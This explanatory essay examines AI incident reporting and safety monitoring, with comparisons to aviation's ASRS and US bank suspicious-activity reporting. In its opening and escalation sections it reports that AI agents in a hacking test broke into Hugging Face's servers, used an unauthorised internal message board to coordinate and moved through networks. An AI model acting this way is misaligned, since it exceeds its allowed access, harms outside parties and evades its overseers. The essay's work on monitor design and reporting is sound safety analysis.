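# Incident reporting volume and the effectiveness of AI safety monitoring

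## How a safety signal reaches a decision

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual network activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced the activity to AI agents (models that use software tools on their own) that were taking a test of hacking skill. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI gave that account in an August technical report on a more serious event in July, when agents taking the same test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The June alert is an example of AI safety monitoring, which means watching AI systems for signs of danger in testing and in public use. A related practice, incident reporting, means sending an account of a harmful or nearly harmful event to someone who can assess it. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have long had reporting systems,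 but AI developers and governments are still building theirs, and their designers disagree about how many signals a good system should produce.

### Alerts, reports and metrics

An alert is an automatic notice that a monitoring system has detected something its operators set it to look for. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement at AI companies. Fast filters screen what users type and what the model answers, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs for failures the filters missed. Alerts come quickly and point to a single run or conversation, so they are most useful for deciding whether to stop something. On 19 July an alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to stop the hacking tests in progress, and a day later it disabled that test across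 its systems. The alert could not show how often the company's models behave like that.

A report is an account of an event that a person or organisation sends to someone who will assess it. Users file reports, as do engineers who notice something odd and companies that are legally required to. OpenAI has also published reports about its own models, including six covered in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. Reports catch problems that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the cases. Those were production failures, a wider category than harm, so the figure is not the share of dangerous behaviour that monitors overlook. Some harms are spread so thinly that only the people who suffer them can notice. A report can also give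 an investigator the facts needed to begin: who was hurt, how, and which system was involved.

A safety metric is a number, such as an evaluation score or a rate of bad behaviour, that people use to judge whether a system is safe enough. Metrics most directly affect decisions about releases and safeguards. After the July intrusion, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public product instead of the sparser research set-up. OpenAI was measuring its own product, but the comparison gives a reason to extend the product's safeguards to research, and alerts could not have provided it. Metrics can also give warning before an incident occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and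 Heim, 2025) points out that only tests and similar checks can reveal a dangerous capability that has not yet led to any event. If a test shows that a model needs a safeguard nobody has built yet, the company has grounds to delay the release.

Few alerts leave the company that receives them, so legislators tend to rely on published reports and widely known events when they change the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53, the state's law on the most capable models, did not apply to the July intrusion. OpenAI had already called for amendments to SB 53 that would expand safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In November California published recommendations for new legislation, which *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) summarised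 as safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. This sequence suggests that one well-documented case can influence policy without a large number of other reported cases, though it does not prove that the intrusion led to the recommendations.

### From detection to follow-up

A company learns of safety problems from its monitoring software, its security team, researchers who examine what its models are doing, and customers. Officials have far less information. They depend on company filings, submissions from the public, and the press. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, runs a monitor that searches news media for accounts of AI harm. Few complaints reach a government directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem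 told the retailer or service provider 81 per cent of the time, the manufacturer 26 per cent and a government agency 10 per cent. If AI users behave the same way, most of what they know will end up with the company whose product they used.

Incoming alerts and reports then go through triage, which means ranking them by urgency before anyone investigates them fully. In a company, the on-call staff discard the false alarms, give the rest a severity level and send them to the right team. OpenAI changed its rule for this stage after July. Its monitors now read the written reasoning that models produce as they work, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

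In government, an intake office triages the reports. California's developers file with the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the EU's AI Act directs companies to report to national regulators. A single intake office can serve many agencies. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of all sorts. It forwards those about chemical spills and other ecological damage to the Environmental Protection Agency, and those about railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI field has no standard way of classifying incidents, so two companies may rank the same event differently.

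Escalation means passing a signal to someone with the authority to act on it. This step can fail even when staff have understood the signal correctly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how much that mattered. The company's remedy is to list in advance the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and circumvention of another company's security controls.

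Officials often escalate a matter by handing it to another agency, which works well only where someone has set up a channel between the agencies. US pesticide reports, for example, pass from local to state to national systems. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates. This fragmentation makes it hard for anyone to get a complete view of incidents.

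Who decides depends on the size of the decision. At OpenAI, a paged responder may end an experiment. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's safety leaders, considers questions about a model's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate, then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security practices. In August, OpenAI was still working out who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart after an agent misbehaves, which suggests that this was not entirely clear in June.

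Governments divide decision-making power among offices. A regulator can audit or fine, an attorney general can demand documents and sue, and only a legislature can change a statute. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of the July intrusion in September, served a subpoena later that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. No court has tested his allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The suit came about four months after the intrusion, whereas on-call staff can stop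 a run the same day.

Follow-up covers everything after the decision: repairing the fault, checking the repair, telling the people affected and changing what the monitors look for. Without it, a reporting system only stores reports. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the intrusion, and a month later it published its findings. A government can follow up with an audit or a penalty, or by passing the lesson on to other companies. In US transport, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with the help of outside experts but has no power to regulate. AI has no mature equivalent, and Wei and Heim find no consensus on how to classify or investigate an incident, or on how to check whether the remedy worked.

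### False alarms, base rates and thresholds

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some sources also count near misses as incidents, including Wei and Heim and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. The OECD's definition covers only harm that occurred, and statutes use narrower definitions.

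A false alarm is an alert or report about something harmless. The number of false alarms staff must read depends partly on the monitor's quality and partly on the base rate, which is the share of monitored cases that are dangerous. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem.

Suppose a company monitors 100,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. Its monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Staff receive some 1,009 alerts, 9 of them real, so precision is just under 1 per cent. Now run the same monitor on 100,000 hacking tests in which one session in a hundred is dangerous. It produces 900 real alerts and 990 false ones, and precision rises to about 48 per cent, although nobody has touched the monitor. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches and *f* the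 share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When danger is rare, the second term in the denominator dominates, and even a small *f* fills the queue with false alarms.

A reporting threshold is the level of severity or likelihood above which someone must report an event. Wei and Heim describe several ways to set one, including inviting reports of anything that looks wrong, listing the kinds of event that count, and naming particular outcomes, system behaviours or breaches of procedure. They want a threshold low enough to catch new dangers and high enough that the recipient is not overwhelmed, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows which approach suits AI. Vague requirements also cause problems. When the US road-safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that the problems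 were related to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the same fault the regulator had identified.

### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

The designer of a reporting system must decide more than the threshold. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides, dams and healthcare, and reduced the design of a system to seven choices. Some of the AI examples below are theirs.

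- Policy goal: learning from past events, or holding someone to account for them. Developers who pool accounts of agents that slipped out of test environments are learning; a public complaints line that can set off an official audit serves accountability.
- Who reports and who receives: a user can tell the company behind a chatbot, an outside tester can tell a government agency, and a state government can tell a national one.
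- Type of incident: safety, rights or security. An agent that deletes a company's code damages property, a hiring model that rejects applicants for their race violates their rights, and an outsider who tricks a model into dropping its safeguards breaches its security.
- Level of risk materialised: a hazard (a model can write a cyberweapon), a situation (its developer releases that model to the public), a near miss (a model makes a political deepfake, but social media platforms remove it before it spreads) or a harm event (criminals use a cyberweapon that a model wrote).
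- Enforcement: mandatory, like the reports of serious incidents that the EU's AI Act demands from companies, or voluntary, like submissions to the AI Incident Database.
- Anonymity: an engineer who reports that colleagues switched off a monitor may do so openly, in confidence, so that only the recipient knows the name, or anonymously, so that nobody does.
- What happens after a report: an agency that learns of an escaped agent can share the details with other developers, publish them, audit the company or take regulatory action.

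A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, which is why Wei and Heim find few reporting systems that pursue both learning and accountability. US aviation keeps the two apart by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect voluntary safety reports for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration.

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often left design choices unspecified. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles, most of them from 2023 or earlier, against their seven headings. Only three articles addressed every heading. Eighteen did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory, 13 left out the sender, the recipient or both, and 14 did not specify what the recipient would do with a report.

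That last omission matters because on 27 June the responders already had an alert, had investigated it, and knew that agents were using an internal server to pass messages and move through the network. People disagree about whether another report helps the person who must decide. Advocates of wide reporting think that one more report, perhaps from the team that had seen something similar in May, could have changed the advice. Those who favour a higher threshold worry that each extra report takes time away from the ones that matter. A third camp doubts that any number of reports will help until a particular person has both the authority and the duty to stop the work.

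## The case for reporting widely, near misses included

Advocates of wide reporting want to hear about near misses and minor faults as well as disasters, because disasters are too rare to learn from quickly. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) counted 12 fatal airliner accidents worldwide in 2025, down from 15 in 2024, but deaths rose from 271 to 453. With so few crashes, one bad accident can reverse the trend, so a single year's toll is weak evidence of whether flying has become safer.

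Near misses happen more often than accidents, and sometimes they have the same cause as a later accident. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

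A little arithmetic shows why volume matters here. Suppose a hazard produces *k* near misses for every accident, and people report a fraction *r* of them. Reported near misses then outnumber accidents by *rk* to 1, so the chance that at least one report arrives before the first accident is

*rk* / (1 + *rk*).

If a hazard causes 20 near misses for every accident and people report 5 per cent of the near misses, the chance that they report at least one before the first accident is 50 per cent. If they report half of the near misses, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The calculation assumes that near misses and accidents arise at random from the same hazard, and a warning helps only if someone acts on it.

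### What developers see first

In AI, few people outside the developer can notice a near miss. If a model helps someone with a step towards a biological weapon, the developer can find the conversation in its logs but cannot see what the user does next. A hospital or police force may later see the harm without knowing that a model contributed. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this "detection asymmetry". They argue that for most types of AI incident, only developers can see the hazard before harm occurs, and they also have the least incentive to report it. A company that discloses a near miss risks bad publicity and legal trouble, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

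They conclude that reporting should be mandatory. They found no binding AI framework that, as of April 2026, required companies to report near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses either, although older high-risk industries treat such tracking as a normal part of detection.

The asymmetry argument comes from an exercise in which its authors applied their own eight escalation criteria to ten incidents. The exercise did not measure how much developers withhold, and some of the ten cases weaken the argument. Outside security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and within three minutes had obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. They found it before the leak did much damage, so outsiders caught this near miss. Journalists, intelligence analysts and media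 auditors uncovered a set of Russian influence campaigns, which Gomez and colleagues believe even pooled data from every developer would not have revealed.

The argument is much stronger for events in private conversations and internal tests, which outsiders cannot inspect. OpenAI has published some of its own incidents, but a company that discloses voluntarily chooses what to leave out.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

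The US responded to the TWA crash by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Anyone may file a report. In June 2026 it received 11,992 reports, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022, general aviation pilots 1,896 and air traffic controllers 432. Dispatchers, mechanics and others sent the rest.

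Most reports now reach NASA through the airlines, which run their own reporting programmes and forward copies. NASA's 2025 *Supporting Statement* gave an upper estimate of 126,000 ASRS reports a year, of which airlines would forward 107,100.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system but does not receive the raw reports. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has broken an FAA rule, and so has a reason not to tell the FAA. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has no enforcement role, and it withholds reporters' identities from the FAA.

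Reporters also get legal protection under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, such as from a controller, it may still record it, but a pilot who filed a report can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. To qualify, the pilot must have broken the rule inadvertently, have no other violation on record from the previous five years, and have filed within ten days. This waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached, so the system protects only reports of near misses and lesser problems.

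NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report after it arrives:

1. Two analysts read it within five working days, categorise it and decide how to process it. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics.
2. If the report describes a hazard that someone ought to fix, the analysts send a safety alert to an organisation with the power to fix it. (People write these alerts, unlike the automatic kind that AI monitors produce.) Urgent hazards go out as alert bulletins and the rest as "For Your Information" notices.
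3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and select some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter to clear up a point.
4. They remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the part of the form bearing the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing. The selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

NASA does not verify the reports. It treats them as accounts of what someone experienced and leaves the recipient of an alert to find out whether the hazard is real.

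Very few reports lead to an alert. In June 2026 the analysts issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports. Over the system's whole life, 2.3 million reports have led to more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports and 130 alert bulletins in the first quarter of operation, or one bulletin for every 11 reports. Since then, monthly reports have grown about 25-fold, while monthly alerts have fallen from about 43 to 35.

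That comparison suggests that alerts do not grow in step with reports, but it does not prove that the extra reports are worthless. Early reporters may have cleared a backlog of known hazards, NASA may have become more selective about issuing alerts, and several members of a crew may now report the same event. Reports and alerts have also risen together over shorter periods. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that both were on course to finish 2023 about 52 per cent above their 2020 levels, although the pandemic had reduced flying in 2020.

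Reading all these reports is cheap. NASA puts the processing contract at about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report and, at June's rate, about $7,000 an alert. A single repaired hazard could easily justify that on its own. The other 342 reports are also useful, since researchers use the database to study problems such as fatigue and aborted take-offs.

The effect of the alerts is harder to establish. NASA cannot order anyone to fix the problems they describe, but in 2023 Los Angeles airport responded to one by promising to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread, and the FAA responded to another by arranging to correct a chart. NASA also says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks during critical phases of flight. But it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

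Reporting a hazard repeatedly does not guarantee that it will be fixed, either. In a report that NASA published in August 2026, a controller described small aircraft that were not talking to air traffic control crossing the path of jets landing at Teterboro, near New York. The controller wrote, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years."

### Proposals to do the same for AI

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes three channels for reporting AI incidents in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which was written before California passed SB 53. Organisations would be legally required to report specified incidents to an independent outside body, usually a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report incidents outside this requirement. Ordinary citizens, journalists and watchdog organisations could report through a public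 channel. CSET also recommends a standard way to classify incidents and an independent agency to investigate the most significant ones.

CSET argues that no single reporting channel is enough, and points to healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. ASRS is also voluntary but receives more than 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that incentives to report matter at least as much as making reporting mandatory. A pilot who spends half an hour writing a report may have a penalty waived, but an AI company that volunteers a report to a regulator gets nothing comparable.

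*AI incident reporting*, a paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British policy organisation, argues that the UK government's technology department lacks up-to-date information on failures in the most capable models, misuse such as disinformation campaigns, and harm from AI companions and therapists. The paper proposes that government bodies begin by reporting failures in their own use of AI, such as a system that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits. The department would then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are, and build the capacity to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database that could eventually take reports from every UK regulator.

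The first step is easy because the government can instruct its own departments. But that step would do little to reduce detection asymmetry, since a department that uses a chatbot knows nothing about the developer's internal tests.

Other proposals focus on independent researchers. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a plan by 34 authors for collecting reports of flaws in AI systems from people outside the companies. A flaw is a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a "jailbreak", a request worded so that a model ignores its safeguards. The full paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposes report forms that speed up triage, "bug bounties" that pay people for finding flaws, and coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers at once. In the conference version, Longpre (2025) and the co-authors also ask developers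 to adopt legal safe harbours, so that researchers who report in good faith need not fear a lawsuit.

This plan comes closest to solving the problem that TWA 514 exposed. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a researcher who tells only the first company leaves the others unwarned, as TWA's pilots were. But outside researchers can test only the systems they can access, so they would not have seen OpenAI's agents passing messages on an internal server. Of these proposals, only CSET's mandatory channel could compel a developer to disclose such an event, and only if the law required reports of near misses.

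*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) adds a practical reason to collect reports before writing new rules. Regulators may already have the power to address some of the harms reported, and others may show where new powers are needed.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

The case for reporting near misses depends on them sharing causes with the accidents people want to prevent. The best-known version of this claim comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion.

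Critics dispute both Heinrich's ratio and the inference drawn from it. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are unavailable, and argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. A common example is the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. A review panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. That rate reflected accidents such as slips and falls, and did not measure the risk of a tower overflowing with fuel.

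Defenders accept that critics have refuted Heinrich's fixed ratio, but not the idea that near misses and accidents have common causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested that idea on British railway incidents in a 2004 paper. They sorted causes into 21 types and compared how often each type appeared in near misses, in cases of damage, and in injuries and deaths. Only three types differed significantly. This is decent evidence, although it comes from one industry and Wright and van der Schaaf called the support qualified.

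Texas City also provides some support for reporting near misses. Investigators found that the equipment involved had released flammable vapour at least eight times between 1994 and 2004. These near misses pointed to the disaster, but they were a different sort of event from the injuries that BP was counting.

The defenders have the stronger argument, but it supports only a narrower claim. A near miss is informative when a small change in circumstances would have turned it into the accident in question. A thousand reports of chatbots getting dates wrong would be almost useless for predicting whether an agent will break into another company's servers, but one report of an agent getting past a network boundary might help a lot.

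Reports therefore need to explain how an event happened, and even in aviation they often explain too little. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* cites a government audit of the FAA's data on runway incursions (events in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission). The auditors found that gaps in information about causes made it hard to look for patterns across airports.

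### What aviation has that AI lacks

Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, using the same charts. When one pilot reports a misleading chart, the correction protects every crew that uses the chart, and the lesson may hold for years. AI has some of this uniformity, because many products run on the same few models and jailbreaks spread between them. But developers replace their models every few months, and people may use a single model for writing software, discussing medical symptoms and companionship, so a lesson from one model or use may not apply to the next.

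Aviation's main reporters are trained and licensed. They know what a normal flight looks like, and the FAA's waiver of penalties for those who report helps protect their licences. Most AI users have no comparable training and no licence for a waiver to protect. Engineers at AI companies have the knowledge but may worry most about their employer. The companies face state attorneys general and private lawsuits as well as regulators, and one agency's promise not to punish them would not bind the others unless legislators required it.

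Finally, AI has no counterpart to NASA, which has technical expertise, no power to punish and decades of experience in keeping reporters' names secret. The FAA says the reporting system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. Anonymity would also be harder to provide in AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a detailed account of an unusual AI failure might identify the company even without its name.

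AI developers can often replay logs of what a model did, whereas an ASRS analyst has to telephone a pilot and rely on the pilot's memory. Sidhu and colleagues warn, however, that logging users' data raises privacy concerns. Automation also removes a practical limit on the number of reports. NASA estimates that a report takes about half an hour to write, which gives people some reason to leave out trivial events. Monitoring software can produce thousands of notices in that time, so an AI version of ASRS would need to accept only accounts written by people or find another way to keep the queue short enough to read.

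## The case for fewer reports and a higher bar

Advocates of selective reporting want people to send fewer reports so that the queue stays short. They argue that an official who has time to examine 20 reports a day will examine 20 whether 30 arrive or 3,000, so every weak report she opens takes the place of one that might have mattered. They also argue that people who fear punishment for staying silent will report everything, leaving the recipient unable to tell which cases worried the sender.

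### Two detectors and one review team

An example with invented numbers shows how much reviewers' time matters. A company runs 10 million agent sessions, of which 100 are dangerous. Its reviewers can open 500 alerts. Detector A catches 99 per cent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Detector B catches 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.001 per cent. A looks safer because it misses one dangerous session while B misses 20.

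The earlier formula for precision is a case of Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(danger | alert) = P(alert | danger) × P(danger) / P(alert).

The left-hand side, the probability of danger given an alert, is the precision. For detector A:

1. The base rate, P(danger), is 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.00001.
2. Dangerous sessions that raise an alert make up 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000099 of all sessions, which is 99 sessions.
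3. Harmless sessions that raise an alert make up 0.001 × 0.99999 = 0.00099999 of all sessions, which is about 10,000.
4. Adding the two gives P(alert) = 0.00100989, or about 10,100 alerts.
5. Precision is 0.0000099 / 0.00100989, or about 0.0098. Just under 1 per cent of the alerts are real.

The same steps for detector B give 80 real alerts and about 100 false ones, so precision is 80 / 180, or 44 per cent.

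If the reviewers open 500 of A's alerts at random, they can expect to find about 5 dangerous sessions. With B, they can open all 180 alerts and find the 80 dangerous sessions among them. To find 80 with A, they would have to open about 8,160 alerts, 16 times as many as they can manage. When there are more alerts than the team can read, the expected number of dangerous sessions it finds is its capacity multiplied by the detector's precision. A flags 19 more dangerous sessions than B, but that is almost worthless to a team that can't read every alert, because A also produces more than 9,900 extra alerts.

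The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous session they open, no matter how many false alarms they have just read. That has to be tested in experiments on human reviewers. The calculation also assumes that reviewers choose alerts at random, which no team would do if it had a better method.

Suppose each of A's alerts has a score for how dangerous the session looks, and B is A with a stricter cut-off. B's alerts are then the 180 highest-scoring alerts on A's list. Reviewers who start at the top of A's list find the same 80 dangerous sessions and can still open 320 more alerts, so they do at least as well as with B. If the two detectors work differently, matching B is harder, because at least 80 of A's 99 real alerts must rank in the top 500, which leaves room for at most 420 of the 10,000 false ones.

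So the harm to the team comes from escalating all 10,100 alerts without ranking them, not from collecting widely. Wide collection also gives the company a record of sessions that B would never have flagged, which it can search after something goes wrong. But this reply holds only if software can rank alerts that well in practice, and a company without such software should choose B.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

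Ranking also requires the recipient to be able to tell strong reports from weak ones. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) modelled how US banks report money laundering and showed how punishment can erase that difference. He uses “money laundering” to mean both disguising the proceeds of crime and moving money to pay for crimes such as terrorism.

A bank that notices something odd about a transaction must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The government leaves "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot learn the rule and work around it. Banks that miss something can face large penalties, such as AmSouth Bank's $50 million. But no one fines banks for reporting innocent customers, who have included Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

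The model follows a single transaction:

1. The bank pays to monitor the transaction and receives a private signal that it looks either suspicious or clean. The signal is right more often than not, but never certain.
2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs staff time. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so in the model the government sees only whether the bank filed one.
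3. The government decides how hard to investigate. More effort costs more and gives a better chance of discovering the truth.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

An invented example illustrates what happens as the fine rises. A bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 10 are laundering, and its signal is right 90 per cent of the time. Then 108 transactions look suspicious and 9 of them are laundering, so a suspicious-looking transaction has an 8.3 per cent chance of being laundering. Of the 892 that look clean, one is laundering, a chance of about 0.11 per cent. Each report costs $50 to file, and investigators would uncover a tenth of any laundering the bank didn't report.

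If the fine is $100,000, not reporting a clean-looking transaction costs the bank an average of 0.0011 × 0.10 × $100,000, or about $11. That is less than the cost of a report, so the bank reports only the 108 suspicious transactions. If the fine is $1 million, not reporting a clean-looking transaction costs about $112, and the bank saves money by reporting all 1,000. The bank switches to reporting everything when the fine reaches about $446,000.

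Above that level the reports are useless, because one per cent of the reported transactions are laundering, the same share as among all transactions. Very low fines also fail, because the bank then saves money by not monitoring at all. As the fine rises, prosecutions therefore increase at first and later fall back to where they would be if nobody reported anything. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the curve in economics that shows tax revenue eventually falling as tax rates rise. An excessive fine leaves the country worse off than no fine, because the bank spends money on reports that help nobody.

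The bank responds to the fine multiplied by the chance of discovery, so a government that investigates more should lower its fines. Takáts concluded that fines on banks should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because greater harm justifies more investigation. Fines should also fall as reporting becomes cheaper. In the example, software that cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5 would make the bank report everything once the fine passed about $45,000.

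Takáts proposed three remedies. Regulators could reduce fines, offer a safe harbour (a period in which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines), or charge a fee for each report. The reason for a fee is that each report makes the others less useful, and the bank that sends it does not bear that loss. If the government returned the money to the banking industry as a whole, the fee would discourage weak reports without making banks poorer on average. Aviation's regulator does nearly the opposite and rewards pilots for reporting, because it worries more about incidents going unreported.

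Takáts's evidence fits his model but does not prove it. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that institutions were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But many other things changed in those years, including prosecutors' priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Takáts also had to rely on rough estimates that the amount of laundering had stayed constant. He acknowledged that the evidence was scattered and offered his remedies as suggestions.

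In Italy, however, official inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) report this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, which uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. This is better evidence than a national trend, and it counts against the view that more pressure always produces junk. It is still consistent with Takáts's curve, which rises before it falls, because Italian banks may not have reached the peak.

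### What happens to 4.8 million bank reports

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance services, estimates that continuing and amended filings add about 20 per cent to the official count.

FinCEN's review does not give the share of SARs that led to action, possibly because FinCEN does not have the data. According to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies tell FinCEN little about how they use the reports.

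Critics of the system often fill the gap with a figure of 4 per cent from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. The institute found that banks in its study filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017 and that about 4 per cent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. In a letter to FinCEN, two Republican chairmen from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the 4 per cent alongside the 4.8 million SARs of 2025, although their footnote traces it to the institute's 2018 report. Nobody has shown that the old percentage applies to the new total. The institute's members pay to file these reports, and the chairmen want higher filing thresholds, so both benefit from a low figure. The figure may also miss some cases in which investigators used a report, because a bank is likely to learn of a follow-up only if an investigator contacts it.

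Anthony (2026) gave Congress a more dramatic comparison, between 28.7 million reports and only 275 investigations. Anthony is at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting regime on privacy grounds. Of the 28.7 million reports, 21.5 million are not SARs but currency transaction reports, which institutions must file for cash transactions above $10,000 even when nothing looks wrong. The Cato Institute (2026) calculated the 275 itself from figures on criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. That number leaves out every investigation that the FBI or another agency began because of a report.

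The agencies that use the reports cite other figures. The IRS says that 11.7 per cent of its criminal investigations in 2025 originated from a filing under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind both kinds of report, and that in nearly 80 per cent the main subject was associated with SARs. FinCEN says that 38.8 per cent of the FBI's active investigations in its complex financial crime programme had links to SARs or currency reports, and that officials searched the database 63.9 million times in the year. But FinCEN runs the system and has an interest in showing that it is useful. A link also does not prove that a report helped, since people who move large sums are likely to appear in the database anyway. Around 90 per cent of the roughly 1,400 users FinCEN surveyed found the data valuable, but it warned that a low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

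These figures can all be correct, because the critics count reports and the agencies count investigations. SARs are poor alarms if very few of them lead anyone to start an investigation, but they may still be useful records, because an investigator who already has a suspect can search for a name and ignore the millions of other filings. The database's size does that investigator little harm, just as detector A's long list does little harm to reviewers who can rank it. Anti-corruption campaigners want to keep the database for this sort of work. In its *Statement for the Record* (2026), Transparency International U.S. urged Congress not to weaken the tools that investigators use to follow money.

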